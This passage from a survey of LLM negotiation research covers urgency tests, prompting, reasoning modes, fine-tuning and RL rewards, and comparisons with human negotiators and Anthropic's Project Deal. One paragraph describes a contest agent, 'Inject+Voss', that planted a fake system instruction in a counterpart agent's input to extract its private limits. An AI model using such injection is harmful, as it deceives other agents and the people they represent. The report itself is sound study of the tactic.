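| GLM-5.1 | 66.8% | 70.3% | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.4% | 67.6% | 3.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.8% | 61.4% | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.8% | 19.1% | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.9% | 63.8% | −0.1 |
| Program conceding 1% | 25.6% | 29.0% | 3.4 |
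| Program conceding 10% | 28.3% | 29.7% | 1.4 |
| Program conceding 30% | 38.3% | 39.0% | 0.7 |

Most of the models gained, but so did the three trivial programs, which can't recognise urgency. The program that concedes 1 per cent gained about as much as GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7. Only Claude Opus 4.6 gained far more than any of the programs. This doesn't prove that it noticed the urgency, because it already bargained firmly, and firm bargaining gains more when the other side is in a hurry.

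The models' estimates of urgency also provide no evidence that they exploited it. Of the ten models with separate urgency scores, GPT-4o-mini had the smallest average error, 0.192, yet it gained almost nothing from a more urgent counterpart. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest, 0.344, and gained nothing.

Zhang and colleagues then retested three models, making the tested model the more urgent side instead of its counterpart. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 73.8 to 68.9 per cent and Grok 4.20's from 61.4 to 59.5, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed. Deal rates stayed about the same. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pressure on the model reduces the strongest models' advantage.

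The ordinary episodes are a better baseline for that claim. In those, Claude Opus 4.6 earned 65.0 per cent and Grok 4.20 earned 58.8, and both did at least as well when they were supposed to be under pressure. The fall from the first urgency test could therefore have happened entirely because the models no longer faced a hurried opponent. It is also unclear how the pressure could have affected them. Zhang and colleagues list a tested model's inputs, which include its role, its limit and the rounds remaining, but not its urgency, and delay does not reduce its payoff.

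### Stated numbers and described circumstances

These results are only weak evidence that models respond to power when it appears as a number but not when they have to recognise it in a description or in someone's behaviour. The experiments differ in too many other ways. Liang and Xu used mostly newer and larger models than Shah and colleagues, announced both sides' patience to everyone, and built it into the payoffs. In the house sale, each side knew only its own circumstances, which had no effect on its score. GPT-4.1-mini's prices also suggest that a model can respond to a description alone, at least when the description is about the buyer.

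A fair comparison would give the same model the same fact in two forms. One prompt could say that each further round costs the buyer $500, and another that the buyer is paying for a hotel during the talks, at a price equal to $500 per round. The experimenter would run each version both with and without telling the seller about the cost. The model would have trouble recognising a weak position if only the first prompt changed the agreed price, and trouble using that information if neither did.

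Changing the rules can also change who has power. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing, which gives the proposer nearly all the power. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* tested GPT-4 on a version with a third turn, in which the second player could make a counteroffer that the first could only accept or refuse. This gives the power to the second player, who should ask for 9 of the 10 units. GPT-4 had trouble adapting to the new rules, and the study suggests that it may have memorised the standard advice for the original game. The first player also got a larger fraction when the experimenters increased the amount to divide, although neither player's bargaining position had changed.

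None of these experiments varies only the size of an outside option. Liang and Xu set it to zero for both sides, as do Zhang and colleagues. *GLEE* (2024), a collection of language-based economic games, includes a bargaining game with a separate discount factor for each player, but players who never agree also get nothing. Smithline and colleagues draw each side's BATNA at random, so their records could be used to make a first estimate of its effect by comparing how much each model earned with high and low BATNAs when the items and their values were similar.

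An evaluator could easily test how a model uses its outside option by raising the seller's firm rival bid in the machine example from 5,000 to 11,000 in steps of 1,000 and changing nothing else. A price that rose with every step would suggest splitting the difference, while one that rose only after the bid passed 8,000 would suggest the outside-option principle. If the price never changed, that would mean the model had ignored its alternative.

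## Effects of prompting, added reasoning steps and training

What fixes a failure can be evidence of what caused it. Suppose a model playing a seller accepts offers below its reservation value. If it stops once the prompt reminds it to compare offers with that value, it could already make the comparison but wasn't doing so. If the reminder doesn't help and only training does, a missing instruction didn't cause the failure.

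### How much to put in the prompt

Smithline and colleagues wrote seven versions of the prompt for their item-division game. The most basic contains only the rules. Others add worked examples, lists of common mistakes, and advice to infer what the opponent values.

Adding more help to the prompt did not reliably improve results. For some models, no single prompt was best on every kind of mistake, so a developer had to choose which mistakes to accept. o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, did best when given only the rules. Perhaps a model that already works through a problem before answering gains little from being told how, and the extra text distracts it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted bad deals about half as often with one prompt as with two others.

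### Giving the buyer a score to aim for

Oh and colleagues had more success in AgoraBench by showing buyers a formula for rating a purchase, which they call MERIT:

MERIT = 1.01 × surplus share + 0.88 × price reduction + 1.10 × match.

The surplus share is the fraction of the surplus that goes to the buyer. The price reduction is the drop from the seller's first asking price, divided by the difference between that price and the seller's cost. The match measures how similar the goods bought are to the goods wanted, and is 1 if they are the same. The weights come from a survey in which 180 people compared pairs of negotiations.

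A buyer can't calculate the first two terms without the seller's cost, which is hidden, so using the formula leads it to estimate the seller's limit. In one sample, Gemini 1.5 Pro reasoned that the seller had moved a decent amount and so probably had a cost near $400. At that cost, a price of $450 would give the buyer half the surplus. In another sample, it guessed a cost of $350, which would cut its share at the same price to a third. The samples don't show that its estimates were accurate. With an ordinary prompt, which asked only for thoughts before each action, the same model planned to feign disinterest.

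The table gives average MERIT scores for six buyers (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and two open models from OpenAI) facing a DeepSeek V3.2 seller, with deal rates in brackets. In the middle column, a program raises the buyer's offers steadily from 50 to 100 per cent of its budget, and the model supplies only the words.

| Goods on offer | Ordinary prompt | Programmed offers | MERIT in the prompt |
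|---|---|---|---|
| One product | 1.58 (96%) | 1.00 (36%) | 1.75 (97%) |
| Several products | 1.54 (92%) | 1.11 (57%) | 1.79 (96%) |

MERIT rewards reaching a deal as well as getting good terms. Suppose a buyer will pay up to $500 for a camera that costs the seller $400, and the seller first asks $550. A price of $450 scores 2.20. A price of $500 leaves the buyer no surplus but still scores 1.40, because the buyer gets the right camera and a discount. Failed talks appear to score zero, so some of the improvement comes from reaching deals more often. When five older models bought from Gemini 1.5 Pro with several products on offer, the feedback raised the deal rate from 90 to nearly 100 per cent but the average score per deal only from 1.51 to 1.58.

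The newer models' results with one product are better evidence of improved bargaining because their deal rate hardly changed. If every product had the camera's numbers, their gain would be about $10 of the $100 surplus.

Two of these buyers scored even higher with the programmed offers than with MERIT in the prompt. Gemini 3 Flash scored 2.12 on single products, up from 2.00, although it closed only 77 per cent of its deals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.86, up from 1.78, and closed 67 per cent. Both were probably paying more than they needed to when they set their own prices, even with the formula in the prompt.

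The give-and-ask plan that failed in the car sale prescribed the form of each offer. The MERIT formula instead makes the model quantify the other side's position. This may be why it worked better, but no single test has included both methods.

### Keeping a record and planning the next move

Zhu and colleagues added two private steps before each message. First, the model updates a record of both sides' offers, the opponent's best offer so far, how important each term seems to be to the opponent, and any limits the opponent has stated or implied. The model must label its guesses as guesses. Then it plans the round by choosing a goal, tactics and a package to propose. The instructions recommend opening ambitiously and conceding on terms that matter less to the model in exchange for gains on terms that matter more. They also tell the model to resist if the opponent retreats from a better earlier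 offer.

The first test was a job negotiation between two copies of the same model, repeated 20 times. The joint gain is shown as a percentage of the largest possible joint gain. In the last column, a failed negotiation counts as zero gain.

| Model | Deals out of 20, without → with | Joint gain within deals | Joint gain over all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 19 → 15 | 85% → 96% | 81% → 72% |
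| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 → 20 | 80% → 90% | 76% → 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 → 12 | 75% → 86% | 75% → 52% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18 → 18 | 84% → 93% | 76% → 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 → 16 | 81% → 90% | 72% → 72% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 16 → 16 | 81% → 89% | 65% → 71% |
| GPT-5 | 19 → 19 | 96% → 97% | 91% → 92% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20 → 18 | 95% → 95% | 95% → 85% |

In completed deals, the first six models improved significantly. GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 already achieved more than 90 per cent of the possible gain and barely changed. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the added steps help weaker models more than the strongest ones.

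When failed talks are counted, only three of the six improved models still come out ahead, and Gemini 2.5 Flash does much worse. Its drop from 20 deals to 12 is too large to attribute to chance, unlike the smaller changes. A deal counts only if both sides' final records of it agree, so some of these failures may be clerical errors, but an employer and a candidate whose records disagree still don't have a usable contract.

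An ablation (a test that removes one component at a time) covered 12 of the 13 models. Record-keeping alone significantly improved three: Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Adding planning raised the number to six. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 improved greatly only when planning was added, so losing track of the offers was probably not their main difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost most of its gain when it also had to plan. The ablation did not include planning alone.

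When different models negotiated several terms with each other and both sides used the added reasoning steps, ERNIE 4.5's share of the surplus rose from 42 to 53 per cent and Grok 3 Mini's from 45 to 53. Shares in a deal add up to one, so other models' shares had to fall. Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 59 to 51 per cent, but GPT-4.1 and o4-mini-high, which were already near the bottom, also lost share. The benefit did not extend to negotiations over a single price, where ERNIE 4.5 remained last.

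The added reasoning steps also made bad deals more common. GPT-4.1 accepted terms below its BATNA in 10.4 per cent of its multi-term deals, up from 3.2 per cent, and o4-mini-high did so in 3.2 per cent, up from 0.4 per cent. The rate rose for eight of the 13 models, including both Claude models, which had no such deals before. It fell only for ERNIE 4.5, from 7.0 to 1.8 per cent.

Neither added prompt instructs the model to add up a package's value and compare the total with its BATNA. The extra text may even make the arithmetic less accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 calculated its payoff correctly 80 per cent of the time without the added steps and 57 per cent with them. Worse arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 was right only about 5 per cent of the time in both conditions, and ERNIE 4.5's deals got safer even as its arithmetic got worse. GPT-4.1 may have received worse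 offers because its opponents were now planning too. A calculator and an automatic check against the BATNA would address this failure more directly than a strategy module.

### Longer reasoning

Developers can switch reasoning on or off in many recent models. Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Thought*, compared the two modes in three games, each played by two copies of the same model. In Deal or No Deal, the players divide items that they value differently. In Air Balloon, they choose which items to keep under a weight limit. In Clean Up, which is more a coordination task than a negotiation, each player moves objects on a private grid until the two grids match. These are the English-language scores out of 100, first without reasoning and then with it.

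| Model | Deal or No Deal | Air Balloon | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32 → 88 | 80 → 98 | 75 → 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 24 → 76 | 82 → 98 | 77 → 97 |
| Claude 4 | 90 → 94 | 26 → 84 | 82 → 86 |
| Qwen3-80B | 23 → 58 | 0 → 89 | 36 → 88 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 4 → 19 | 13 → 14 | 35 → 29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44 → 24 | 41 → 2 | 28 → 4 |

With added reasoning, GPT-5's average score rose from 62.5 to 95.2. Hakimov and colleagues report an improvement of 31.4 per cent and a cost increase of nearly 400 per cent. The first figure probably means points, averaged over English, German and Italian. Llama got worse in every game, but its "reasoning" version is a separate model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its own R1, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

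These gains are less informative about bargaining than they look. Each score multiplies the quality of the outcomes by the percentage of games the model completed without breaking the rules, and Deal or No Deal doesn't let a model retry after a badly formatted message. Qwen3's zero in Air Balloon looks more like a failure to follow the format than a complete inability to negotiate. Quality also depends on the pair's joint result, so a model that used reasoning to win a larger share at its partner's expense would raise its score little or not at all. In Deal or No Deal, both players get zero if they fail to agree, so there is no outside option to reason about.

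The AgoraBench results, which measure the buyer's own outcome, show much smaller effects. With the ordinary prompt, switching on reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score from 1.85 to 2.00 for single products and from 1.95 to 2.06 for several. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell slightly from 1.68 to 1.65 for single products and stayed at 1.63 for several. Even in the ordinary mode, both models had to write out their thoughts before acting, which may have left less for the longer reasoning to add. Putting MERIT in the prompt still raised both models' scores by between 0.13 and 0.25 when they were reasoning, so longer reasoning alone did not lead them to do what the formula prompted.

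### Learning from examples, then from rewards

Bergemann and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, DeepSeek-R1 negotiated against itself, and the Qwen models learned to reproduce each of its moves given everything said before. In the second, reinforcement learning, each model bargained with GPT-4.1 and adjusted its behaviour according to a numerical reward. The models were then tested against GPT-4.1 again and against o3-mini, which they had not met in training.

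| Result | Opponent | Untrained | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer's surplus share | GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 8B buyer's surplus share | o3-mini | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |
| 14B seller's deal rate | GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 14B seller's deal rate | o3-mini | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |
| 8B seller's violations, no-deal cases | GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
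| 8B seller's violations, no-deal cases | o3-mini | 4.0% | 0.25% | 6.5% |

Fine-tuning roughly doubled the surplus share in most conditions and usually lowered the deal rate. Reinforcement learning then reversed both changes.

The untrained 8B seller sold below its limit in 16 of 400 no-deal cases against each opponent, even though its prompt contained the limit, the payoff formula and a checking routine. After it was trained on examples from a stronger negotiator, it did so once or twice. The examples evidently taught it to apply a rule that was already in its prompt.

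Fine-tuning also helped most where the untrained model was weakest. Against o3-mini, the 8B buyer's share on the cheapest fifth of items rose from 1.8 to 31.5 per cent. This buyer was also the main exception to the fall in deal rates, as the proportion of possible deals it closed with GPT-4.1 rose from 53.5 to 69.8 per cent. When missed deals are counted as zero, its average share rose from 12 to 28 per cent.

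The same training taught the 14B seller to hold out for more, but it held out too long and earned less on average. Fine-tuned sellers took between 51 and 68 per cent of the surplus in the deals they closed, depending on the price bracket. Even at 68 per cent, a seller that closes only 49.3 per cent of its negotiations averages 34 per cent of the surplus, less than the 38 per cent it earned before training.

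### A reward that doesn't punish bad deals

The reward in the second stage has four parts:

reward = 0.5 × readable commands + 0.5 × commands that run + 0.5 × consistency + surplus share.

Every part lies between 0 and 1. Consistency means not accepting or proposing terms worse than ones already rejected. The surplus share counts as zero if there is no deal or if the model accepts a deal worse than its limit. The table assumes a seller with perfect marks on the first three parts, which are worth 1.5 together.

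| What the seller does | Seller's limit | Buyer's limit | Seller's real gain | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks away when no deal is possible | 13,000 | 12,000 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Sells at 11,000 when no deal is possible | 13,000 | 12,000 | −2,000 | 1.5 |
| Fails to agree when a deal is possible | 6,000 | 12,000 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Sells at 6,600 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 600 | 1.6 |
| Sells at 9,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 3,000 | 2.0 |

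The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model play the same negotiation eight times. It makes the moves from above-average attempts more likely and the others less likely, in proportion to

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose that in the no-deal case the seller walks away five times and sells at 11,000 three times. All eight rewards are 1.5, so the model learns nothing from the three sales made at a loss. In the case where a deal is possible, suppose it sells at 9,000 four times and fails to agree four times. The sales score +1 and the failures −1, so the model becomes more inclined to close. Since it can't see the buyer's limit, it may also become more inclined to close at a loss, and the reward won't correct this.

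Bergemann and colleagues blame this flaw for both the return of the violations and the loss of surplus. Their explanation of the violations is convincing for the 8B seller, though the 14B seller had the same reward and kept its violations at or below 0.25 per cent. Their explanation of the lost surplus is harder to accept, because the reward does favour firm bargaining whenever it is profitable. A seller that always took 6,600 would average a reward of 1.6, while one that held out for 9,000 and succeeded half the time would average 1.75.

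The 14B seller's change fits the reward, since closing nearly every deal raised its average to about 40 per cent of the surplus. The 8B buyer's change does not fit the surplus part of the reward, because its average fell from 28 per cent after fine-tuning to at most 20.4 per cent after reinforcement learning, even assuming it closed every deal. The other three parts make up 1.5 of the possible 2.5 points, so the model may have gained more from short, tidy negotiations than it lost in price. Talks that overran the model's context limit received no reward, which may also have favoured quick settlements.

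Bergemann and colleagues propose an explicit penalty for deals beyond the limit. If the penalty were one point, the sale at 11,000 would score 0.5 instead of 1.5, and the three losses in the example would count against the model. They also suggest training against several opponents and teaching the model to respect its limit before rewarding it for surplus.

### Reinforcement learning at four sizes

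Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, skipped the imitation stage and trained four Gemma 4 models only as sellers. The parties negotiate contracts with seven to ten terms. The reward for a deal is the seller's own payoff, scaled from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best. The penalty for failing to agree is 0.3, with further penalties of up to 0.05 each for unreadable turns and for long talks.

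The buyers in training were GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. In the test, each seller faced Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra in the same 1,152 negotiations. The scores below are average payoffs, counting each failure as −0.3. The learning rate controls how much the model changes at each training step.

| Model size (effective parameters) | Untrained | Standard learning rate, 104 steps | Triple learning rate, 56 steps |
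|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 12 billion | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 31 billion | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

At the standard learning rate, the gain from training grew with model size, from nothing for the smallest model to 0.078 for the largest. Tripling the rate gave both small models clear gains in about half as many steps, so the results at the standard rate don't show that small models can't learn to negotiate. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once, and the two smaller models have a different architecture from the larger ones, so they don't claim a general relationship between size and gain.

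Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra scored 0.515 and 0.504 as the seller. The best 12-billion-parameter model beat both, but it had already matched them before training. The 4.5-billion-parameter model's result is more striking because training raised it from well below them to about the same level.

The trained sellers learned to open with a concrete, ambitious package. The larger two, trained at the triple rate, named terms in their first message in 77 per cent and nearly 100 per cent of negotiations, while no untrained seller did so in more than 26 per cent. Those openings would have been worth about 0.75 to the seller if the buyer had accepted them unchanged, and the final deals were worth about 0.13 less. Tabacof and Joglekar can't say whether the openings caused the gains, but high openings were also associated with large surplus shares in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament.

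This reward favours closing even more strongly than the Qwen models' reward, because the seller loses 0.3 if there is no deal, whereas the Qwen reward has no such penalty. Yet at the triple rate, the smallest and largest sellers got better terms without closing fewer deals. A reward that favours agreement therefore doesn't necessarily make a model accept worse terms. This is another reason to doubt that such a reward fully explains the surplus the Qwen models lost.

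Some of what the models learned was narrow. In a used-car sale, which was not part of the training, only two of the eight trained versions improved by more than chance would explain. When Tabacof and Joglekar raised the learning rate tenfold for the smallest model, its average rose by 0.05, but it did far better against GPT-5.6-Terra, a model related to its training opponents, than against Claude Sonnet 5. Stray fragments of its formatted commands also appeared in 92 per cent of its messages.

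Fine-tuning on good examples can improve the deal rate more than the terms of the deals. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on negotiations that people had preferred. With several products on offer, its MERIT score rose from 0.99 to 1.46, but nearly nine tenths of that gain came from its deal rate rising from 65 to 93 per cent. With one product, the model already reached a deal in 89 per cent of negotiations before fine-tuning, and its score hardly changed.

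None of these experiments trained a model to use an outside option of varying value. The Gemma sellers were trained in negotiations where even their worst possible contract was worth 0.3 more than no deal. If such a seller had a rival offer worth 0.4 on the same scale, it should refuse any contract worth less, but its training rewarded it for accepting one worth 0.1 when the alternative was no deal. Replacing the fixed penalty for no deal with the value of a rival offer, stated in the prompt and different in each negotiation, would reward the seller for walking away when that was the better choice.

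## Comparison with human negotiators and real transactions

A model can beat other models and still negotiate poorly by human standards. Experimenters have to give models and people the same task to compare them. They also have to let models trade things that people really own to learn whether the results hold outside a test.

### Students and GPT-5

For *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues recruited students at the end of negotiation courses at an American business school. In a job negotiation, 23 pairs of students achieved an average of 87.4 per cent of the largest possible joint gain. Each of 13 models played the same negotiation against a copy of itself. GPT-5 (96 per cent), Gemini 3 Pro (95) and Grok 4 (94) did significantly better than the students. Six models did significantly worse, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 (82) down to Gemini 2.5 Flash (75).

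When failed talks are counted as zero, Grok 4's average drops to 85 per cent, which is slightly below the students' average if all 23 pairs reached a deal. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro still average more than the students.

Zhu and colleagues also had students negotiate with GPT-5. In one exercise, the sale of a small property, they negotiated only the price. In the other, they negotiated a job offer with seven terms. This was a take-home final assignment, given just after a lesson on trading one term for another.

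| | Property sale | Job offer |
|---|---|---|
| Completed sessions | 89, of which 82 ended in a deal | 55, of which 51 ended in a deal |
| Deals compared | 68 | 40 |
| Student's role | Always the seller | Recruiter or candidate, at random |
| GPT-5's added reasoning steps | In half of the deals | In all of them |
| GPT-5's surplus share | 60.3% | 46.2% |
| Students' surplus share (95% interval) | 39.7% (35.5–44.2%) | 53.8% (44.5–62.9%) |

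Zhu and colleagues compared GPT-5's gains with the students' using a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences within each session. Its effect size runs from −1, if GPT-5 did better every time, to 1, if the student did. In the property sale, GPT-5 took 58 per cent of the surplus without the added reasoning steps (effect −0.48, *p* = 0.019) and 62 per cent with them (effect −0.83, *p* < 0.0001). The difference between the two versions of GPT-5 could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.21). In the job offer, the students had a small lead that could also be due to chance (effect 0.20, *p* = 0.27).

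GPT-5 played the buyer in the property sale, and that role could account for all of its lead over the students. In the benchmark's other price case, the contractor's quote, Zhu and colleagues' estimates imply that one role would get about 62 per cent of the surplus between two equally skilled models, an advantage at least as large as GPT-5's lead. The buyer's role could also have held GPT-5 back, since most models in TERMS-Bench did better as sellers. Having students buy in half of the sessions would have shown how much the role affected the result.

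GPT-5 was also an unusually strong opponent. It ranked first of the 13 models in the contractor's quote, and the skill scores predict that it would take about 71 per cent of the surplus from Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the property sale favoured neither role, GPT-5's 58 per cent would put the students about level with Grok 4.1 Fast, which ranked second. This rough comparison between two different cases suggests that most of these models would not have beaten the students on price.

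The job-offer negotiation doesn't establish that people and GPT-5 negotiate equally well. With 40 deals, the test could reliably detect only a medium or larger difference, and Zhu and colleagues claim only that they found no difference. Every student received the extra lesson, so the results can't show how much it helped. Students working at home may also have had help, perhaps from another chatbot.

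The students' incentives matter most for judging how they used their outside options. They received course credit and individual feedback, and wrote an analysis of their own performance. Those who completed a deal could also win a $200 lottery prize. Walking away meant giving up that chance, so even a deal slightly worse than the BATNA in the exercise could be worth accepting. Zhu and colleagues cite a 1999 review of 74 experiments in which the size of the payment made little difference to bargaining, but here the prize also depended on reaching a deal. The deal rates of 92 and 93 per cent are therefore weak evidence of when these students would normally walk away.

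People may also bargain differently because their opponent is a machine. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), participants divided 100 points with another person or with a GPT-based agent. The two players took turns making up to three offers. Each refusal cut the value of the first proposer's points by 40 per cent and the other player's by 60 per cent, and both got nothing if the third offer was refused. Two players who cared only about their own points would agree at once on 84 for the first proposer and 16 for the other.

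Participants offered more to people than to the agent. They were more willing to accept an unfair offer from the agent when its earnings could go to another participant. The *PieArena* students may therefore have bargained harder with GPT-5 than they would have with a person or an agent negotiating on a person's behalf.

### Equal totals from different bargaining

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, paid 216 people according to how much they gained from trading. Groups of three played games with two, three or four colours of chips, and each player started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player had private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. Without talking, players took turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, making nine proposals in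 total.

The experimenters then replayed the same games with three copies of the same player, which was GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or a Bayesian program. The program kept a probability for each set of values the other players might have, and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

The Bayesian groups achieved 74 to 80 per cent of the largest possible joint gain, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o both achieved between 54 and 69 per cent, and Gemini achieved between 42 and 45 per cent. With three colours, GPT-4o reached 62 per cent and people reached 59 per cent.

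People and GPT-4o reached these similar totals in different ways. People usually asked for about as many chips as they offered. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and other copies of the same model readily accepted. The Bayesian program asked for more than it offered, and the other players often refused.

Suppose a player who values blue chips at $0.90 wants five of them from a player who values them at $0.20.

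| Green chips offered for five blue | Proposer's gain | Other player's gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $3.00 | $0.50 | $3.50 |
| 5 | $2.00 | $1.50 | $3.50 |
| 8 | $0.50 | $3.00 | $3.50 |

The joint gain is the same in every row, so a group's total can't show whether its members bargain hard or give value away. Qian and colleagues never mixed people, models and programs in one group, so whatever one copy of GPT-4o gave away, another copy received. Against the Bayesian program, GPT-4o would probably have lost much of that value.

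A player's outside option in this game is to keep its chips. Both language models proposed trades that were worse for them than this option more often than people did. People were also playing for money, although those who finished with less than they started with received no bonus but didn't have to pay.

The game also comes closer than most price tests to modeling an alternative that changes during the talks, because each trade affects which later trades a player can make. In one example, a player gave nine red chips for nine blue and gained $1.80. The next proposal, ten for ten, would have gained the player $2.00, but the player no longer had enough red chips. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-4o's readiness to agree often led to missed opportunities of this kind. They identified these opportunities in hindsight, though, and taking $1.80 was a mistake only if the player had reason to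 expect a better offer.

These results concern models from 2024. Qian and colleagues also tried the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but neither could reliably propose a valid trade.

### Claude agents trading employees' belongings

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real goods for the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each employee then had a Claude agent with $100 to spend, which posted offers and haggled in a Slack channel without consulting them. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

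Anthropic ran three more markets at the same time without carrying out the trades. In two of the four markets, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest.

| Effect of having Opus 4.5 instead of Haiku 4.5 | Estimate | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
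| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

These differences are 12 to 13 per cent of the average price, which was about $20. Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model on the price of the same item, so most of it probably comes from differences in what the two groups bought.

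Better haggling is only one possible reason for Opus's advantage. When Opus sold a lab-grown ruby, it asked $60 and several interested buyers bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35. Opus did better partly because rival buyers gave it a better outside option. Anthropic acknowledges that its price estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. Finding them is a useful skill, but a test with one buyer and one seller can't measure it.

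Anthropic's main results compare what the two models achieved but don't include how often an agent sold below its owner's minimum. Anthropic could calculate this from the minimums recorded in the interviews. Measuring surplus shares would be harder, because a stated minimum may be an opening position and many owners had probably never thought about what they would do with an unsold item.

Owners didn't reliably notice when they had the weaker agent. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. They rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. A company that judged its negotiating agent by whether staff were happy with the deals could miss a loss of this size.

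Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had little effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but their owners had named asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking price, the difference was about $1 and not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less.

Liang and Xu warn against concluding that a more capable agent always gets better terms. Opus and Haiku come from the same company, and in their own experiments the stronger model's advantage held only between models from the same company. The participants were also colleagues trading small items with money they had been given, and some asked their agents to be nice.

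### A competition between prompts

In *Project Deal*, the model mattered more than the owner's instructions. Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) studied the instructions in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, inviting people from more than 40 countries to write prompts for agents that then negotiated with each other over prices and contracts with several terms. Liang and Xu give the final totals as 182,812 negotiations and 286 prompt writers.

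Agents that acted warmly did better on every main measure, including reaching deals and the other side's satisfaction. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose prompt told it that only winning mattered. Other agents often walked away from it, and it claimed little value. "Therapist 2.0" built rapport first, then used what it had learned to get as much as it could, and did well at both.

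These are correlations between styles and results. People who wrote warm prompts may also have written prompts that were better in other ways. Longer conversations failed more often, but talks that are going badly tend to last longer, so length may not have caused the failures.

The walkouts show that agents will leave a negotiation when the other side is aggressive enough, though an agent that left because of the tone might have given up a good deal.

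The overall winner, "NegoMate", set a range of acceptable prices and a walk-away threshold before every negotiation. It also analysed its role, the value of each term and the other side's likely priorities, and compared several strategies. Its success fits the advice to work out a limit in advance, but its prompt combined so many steps that we can't tell from the competition how much the threshold contributed.

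Another successful agent, "Inject+Voss", tricked the other side into revealing its limit. It sent a message disguised as a system instruction, which asked the counterpart to list three offers, from its opening to its best and final one, and promised that the answers would stay hidden. When the counterpart later proposed something worse, the agent asked how it was supposed to do that. Its counterparts were among the least satisfied in the competition, which lowered its overall ranking because satisfaction counted towards the score.

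A model can never accept a deal worse than its reservation value and still lose most of the surplus by revealing that value. In TERMS-Bench, learning the counterpart's limit raised GPT-5's share of the surplus by 33 points. A company would need to test whether its agent keeps its limit secret as well as whether it stays within that limit.

### Beyond a price and a fixed alternative

*PieArena* offers some evidence of how far results from price bargaining carry over to other negotiations. The table shows how six of the 13 models ranked in each of its three cases when run without the added reasoning steps.

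| Model | Contractor's price | Job offer | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7 | 2 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 4 | 9 |

Across all 13 models, the price case has a rank correlation of about −0.1 with the job offer and about 0.2 with the licence. Many neighbouring ranks are too close to separate, which weakens any correlation. But Claude Opus 4.5 was clearly worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash on price and clearly better on the job offer. A company choosing an agent for complex contracts would learn little from how well the agent bargains over price.

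All three cases give each side a fixed BATNA. None of the experiments described so far measures how a model responds when its alternative is uncertain, or when the experimenter changes it partway through. The ruby sale shows that alternatives change in a live market, but Anthropic didn't control when rival buyers appeared.

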